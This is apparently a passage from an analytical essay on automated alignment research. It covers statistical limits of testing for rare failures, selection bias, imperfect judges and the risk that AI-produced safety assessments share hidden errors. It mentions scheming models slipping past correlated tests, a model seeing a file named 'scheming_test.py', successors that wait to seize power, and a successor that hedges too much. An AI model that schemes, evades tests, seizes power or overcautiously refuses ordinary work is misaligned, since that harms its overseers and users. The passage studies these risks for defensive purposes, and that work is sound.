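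The bound covers only situations like the ones in the sample. An author could send a candidate on 3,000 trading voyages, see it obey the charter every time and conclude that it breaks the charter on fewer than 0.1% of such voyages. But if the cheapest crew satisfied the charter on all 3,000, a candidate whose only goal was to minimize cost would also have obeyed it every time. If one voyage in a thousand is a distinguishing case, the author needs about 3,000 voyages to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

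Picking the best of many candidates weakens the bound further. Say an author trains 50 candidates that all misbehave in 4% of conversations, and tests each in 100 conversations. Each candidate has only a 1.7% chance of showing no misbehavior, but there is about a 57% chance that at least one of the 50 will show none. The rule would then put that candidate's failure rate below 3%, when it is actually 4%. The author can avoid this error by testing the chosen candidate again on new conversations.

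The calculation also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the judge is a copy of an author that does not flag cheap crews as a problem, it may miss all the failures that matter, in which case no number of trials is enough.

There are better ways to measure rare failures than waiting for them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and then correct for how much more likely each answer has become:

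P(harm) ≈ average of [1 if the answer is harmful, otherwise 0] × (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some question once in 10,000 tries, so that a thousand ordinary samples would probably contain none. If an unsafe version of the model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, a thousand of its samples will contain about 100. If the original model is a thousand times less likely to produce each of those answers, each counts as a thousandth of a case. Together they add up to 0.1 cases per 1,000 samples, which matches the original model's rate of one in 10,000.

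This would save an author a lot of sampling on a question it has already thought of. But the author still has to think of the question, and someone has to know what a harmful answer looks like to build the unsafe version and count its failures.

### Failures that take days, or a bigger model

The automated researchers could try hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour on one processor. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect that some harder failures will appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. Showing that a candidate fails less than 1% of the time takes 300 trials without a failure. If each trial lasts a day, comparing 50 candidates takes 15,000 days of agent work, which costs about $1.4 million at $4 an hour, not counting processors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on alignment is harder to get.

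Experiments on larger models are expensive too. Each search ran twelve agents for a week with eight processors each, which comes to about 16,000 processor-hours, or around $40,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. The search on the 32-billion-parameter model used roughly 47 processor-hours per candidate, compared with half an hour of training in the main experiments. A lab can easily afford such a search, but not one with hundreds of candidates the size of its next frontier model.

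Candidates will usually be smaller than the successor, or early versions of it, so they may lack the abilities that would expose a proxy goal. A candidate that is too weak to find a way around a safeguard will leave it alone, whatever its goal is. The fixes for the ten failures carried over to larger models, but those models were only 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, and the researchers had chosen failures that the small models already showed. Ye and colleagues found that the side effects no AI auditor had predicted were also the least likely to reappear in other models, so experiments on candidates may miss the same side effects that auditors fail to predict.

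### Errors that nobody catches

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the strongest case against relying on experiments like these. They consider a chain of models in which Agent N and human researchers together study how to align Agent N+1. That research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If the estimated probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, and it helps to assess Agent N+2.

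They assume that Agent N is honestly trying to help. They worry that its assessment could still look convincing and be badly wrong, because it depends on judgements that people get systematically wrong and can't easily check. One such judgement is how reliably good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in the world. Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do great harm and watch what it does, so they have to test something else and decide how relevant it is.

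Evidence from several experiments is weaker if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose ten experiments each have a 50% chance of exposing a successor with the wrong goal. If they are independent, such a successor gets past all ten about once in 1,000 times. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption and would miss it together, it gets through just over 10% of the time, even though each result may be correct about what that experiment measured.

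Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect them to be worse in AI research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they tend to be wrong together. AI models can produce more work than anyone has time to read, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for human reviewers to follow. They also make some mistakes that a human researcher probably wouldn't. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the file name.

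Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply that their setting is comparatively safe because they use a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, to decide whether a fix works. The benchmark does show whether the score went up, but whether the score represents the intended goal is still a judgement, and their single-test experiments show how easily that judgement can be wrong.

In most fields, later results expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't count on this, because developers may discover the mistake only after they have deployed a misaligned AI. Whether this argument holds depends on how bad the failure is. If a successor hedges too much, developers can train the next one better, as Anthropic did after Claude Opus 4.7. The argument seems right for a successor that waits for a chance to seize power, because developers may not have time to train another.

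One possible remedy is to train agents on research tasks that people can check and hope that the agents' judgement carries over to tasks that people can't. To rely on that, developers would have to predict how the training generalizes, which is the original problem. The other remedy is to break a hard judgement into easier ones that people can check, but existing schemes have no good way to combine the answers when the evidence behind them overlaps.

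In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, similarly compares work on very capable models to "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He doesn't think this necessarily rules out automating alignment research.

### Learning from one generation to predict the next

An automated search can't work on a failure until someone has written a test for it. To help with this, Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose training a model to forecast failures. Its training data would show how developers trained each earlier generation, what that generation could do and which failures its predecessors had. The forecaster would learn to predict the failures of generation N+1 from what people knew at generation N. Before training the next model, developers could use the forecasts to remove risky data and decide which tests to write first. A companion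 tool would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test.

Nobody has reported building this forecaster. It would have few model generations to learn from, and those were trained in similar ways. Its records would also contain only the failures that somebody noticed, so it might learn to predict which failures people tend to find. It would still be useful, because developers often see a mild form of a problem in one model before it becomes serious in a later one, and they could use the forecaster to decide which of many mild problems to take seriously.

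Any capable model could learn from the developers' records. But developers could use the forecaster to measure how much an AI author's self-knowledge helps. They could give it generation N's own account of its values and weak points, and see whether its forecasts for generation N+1 improve. Then they could replace that account with one written by a different model that had seen the same evidence. If the forecasts were just as good, the improvement would not have come from privileged self-knowledge.
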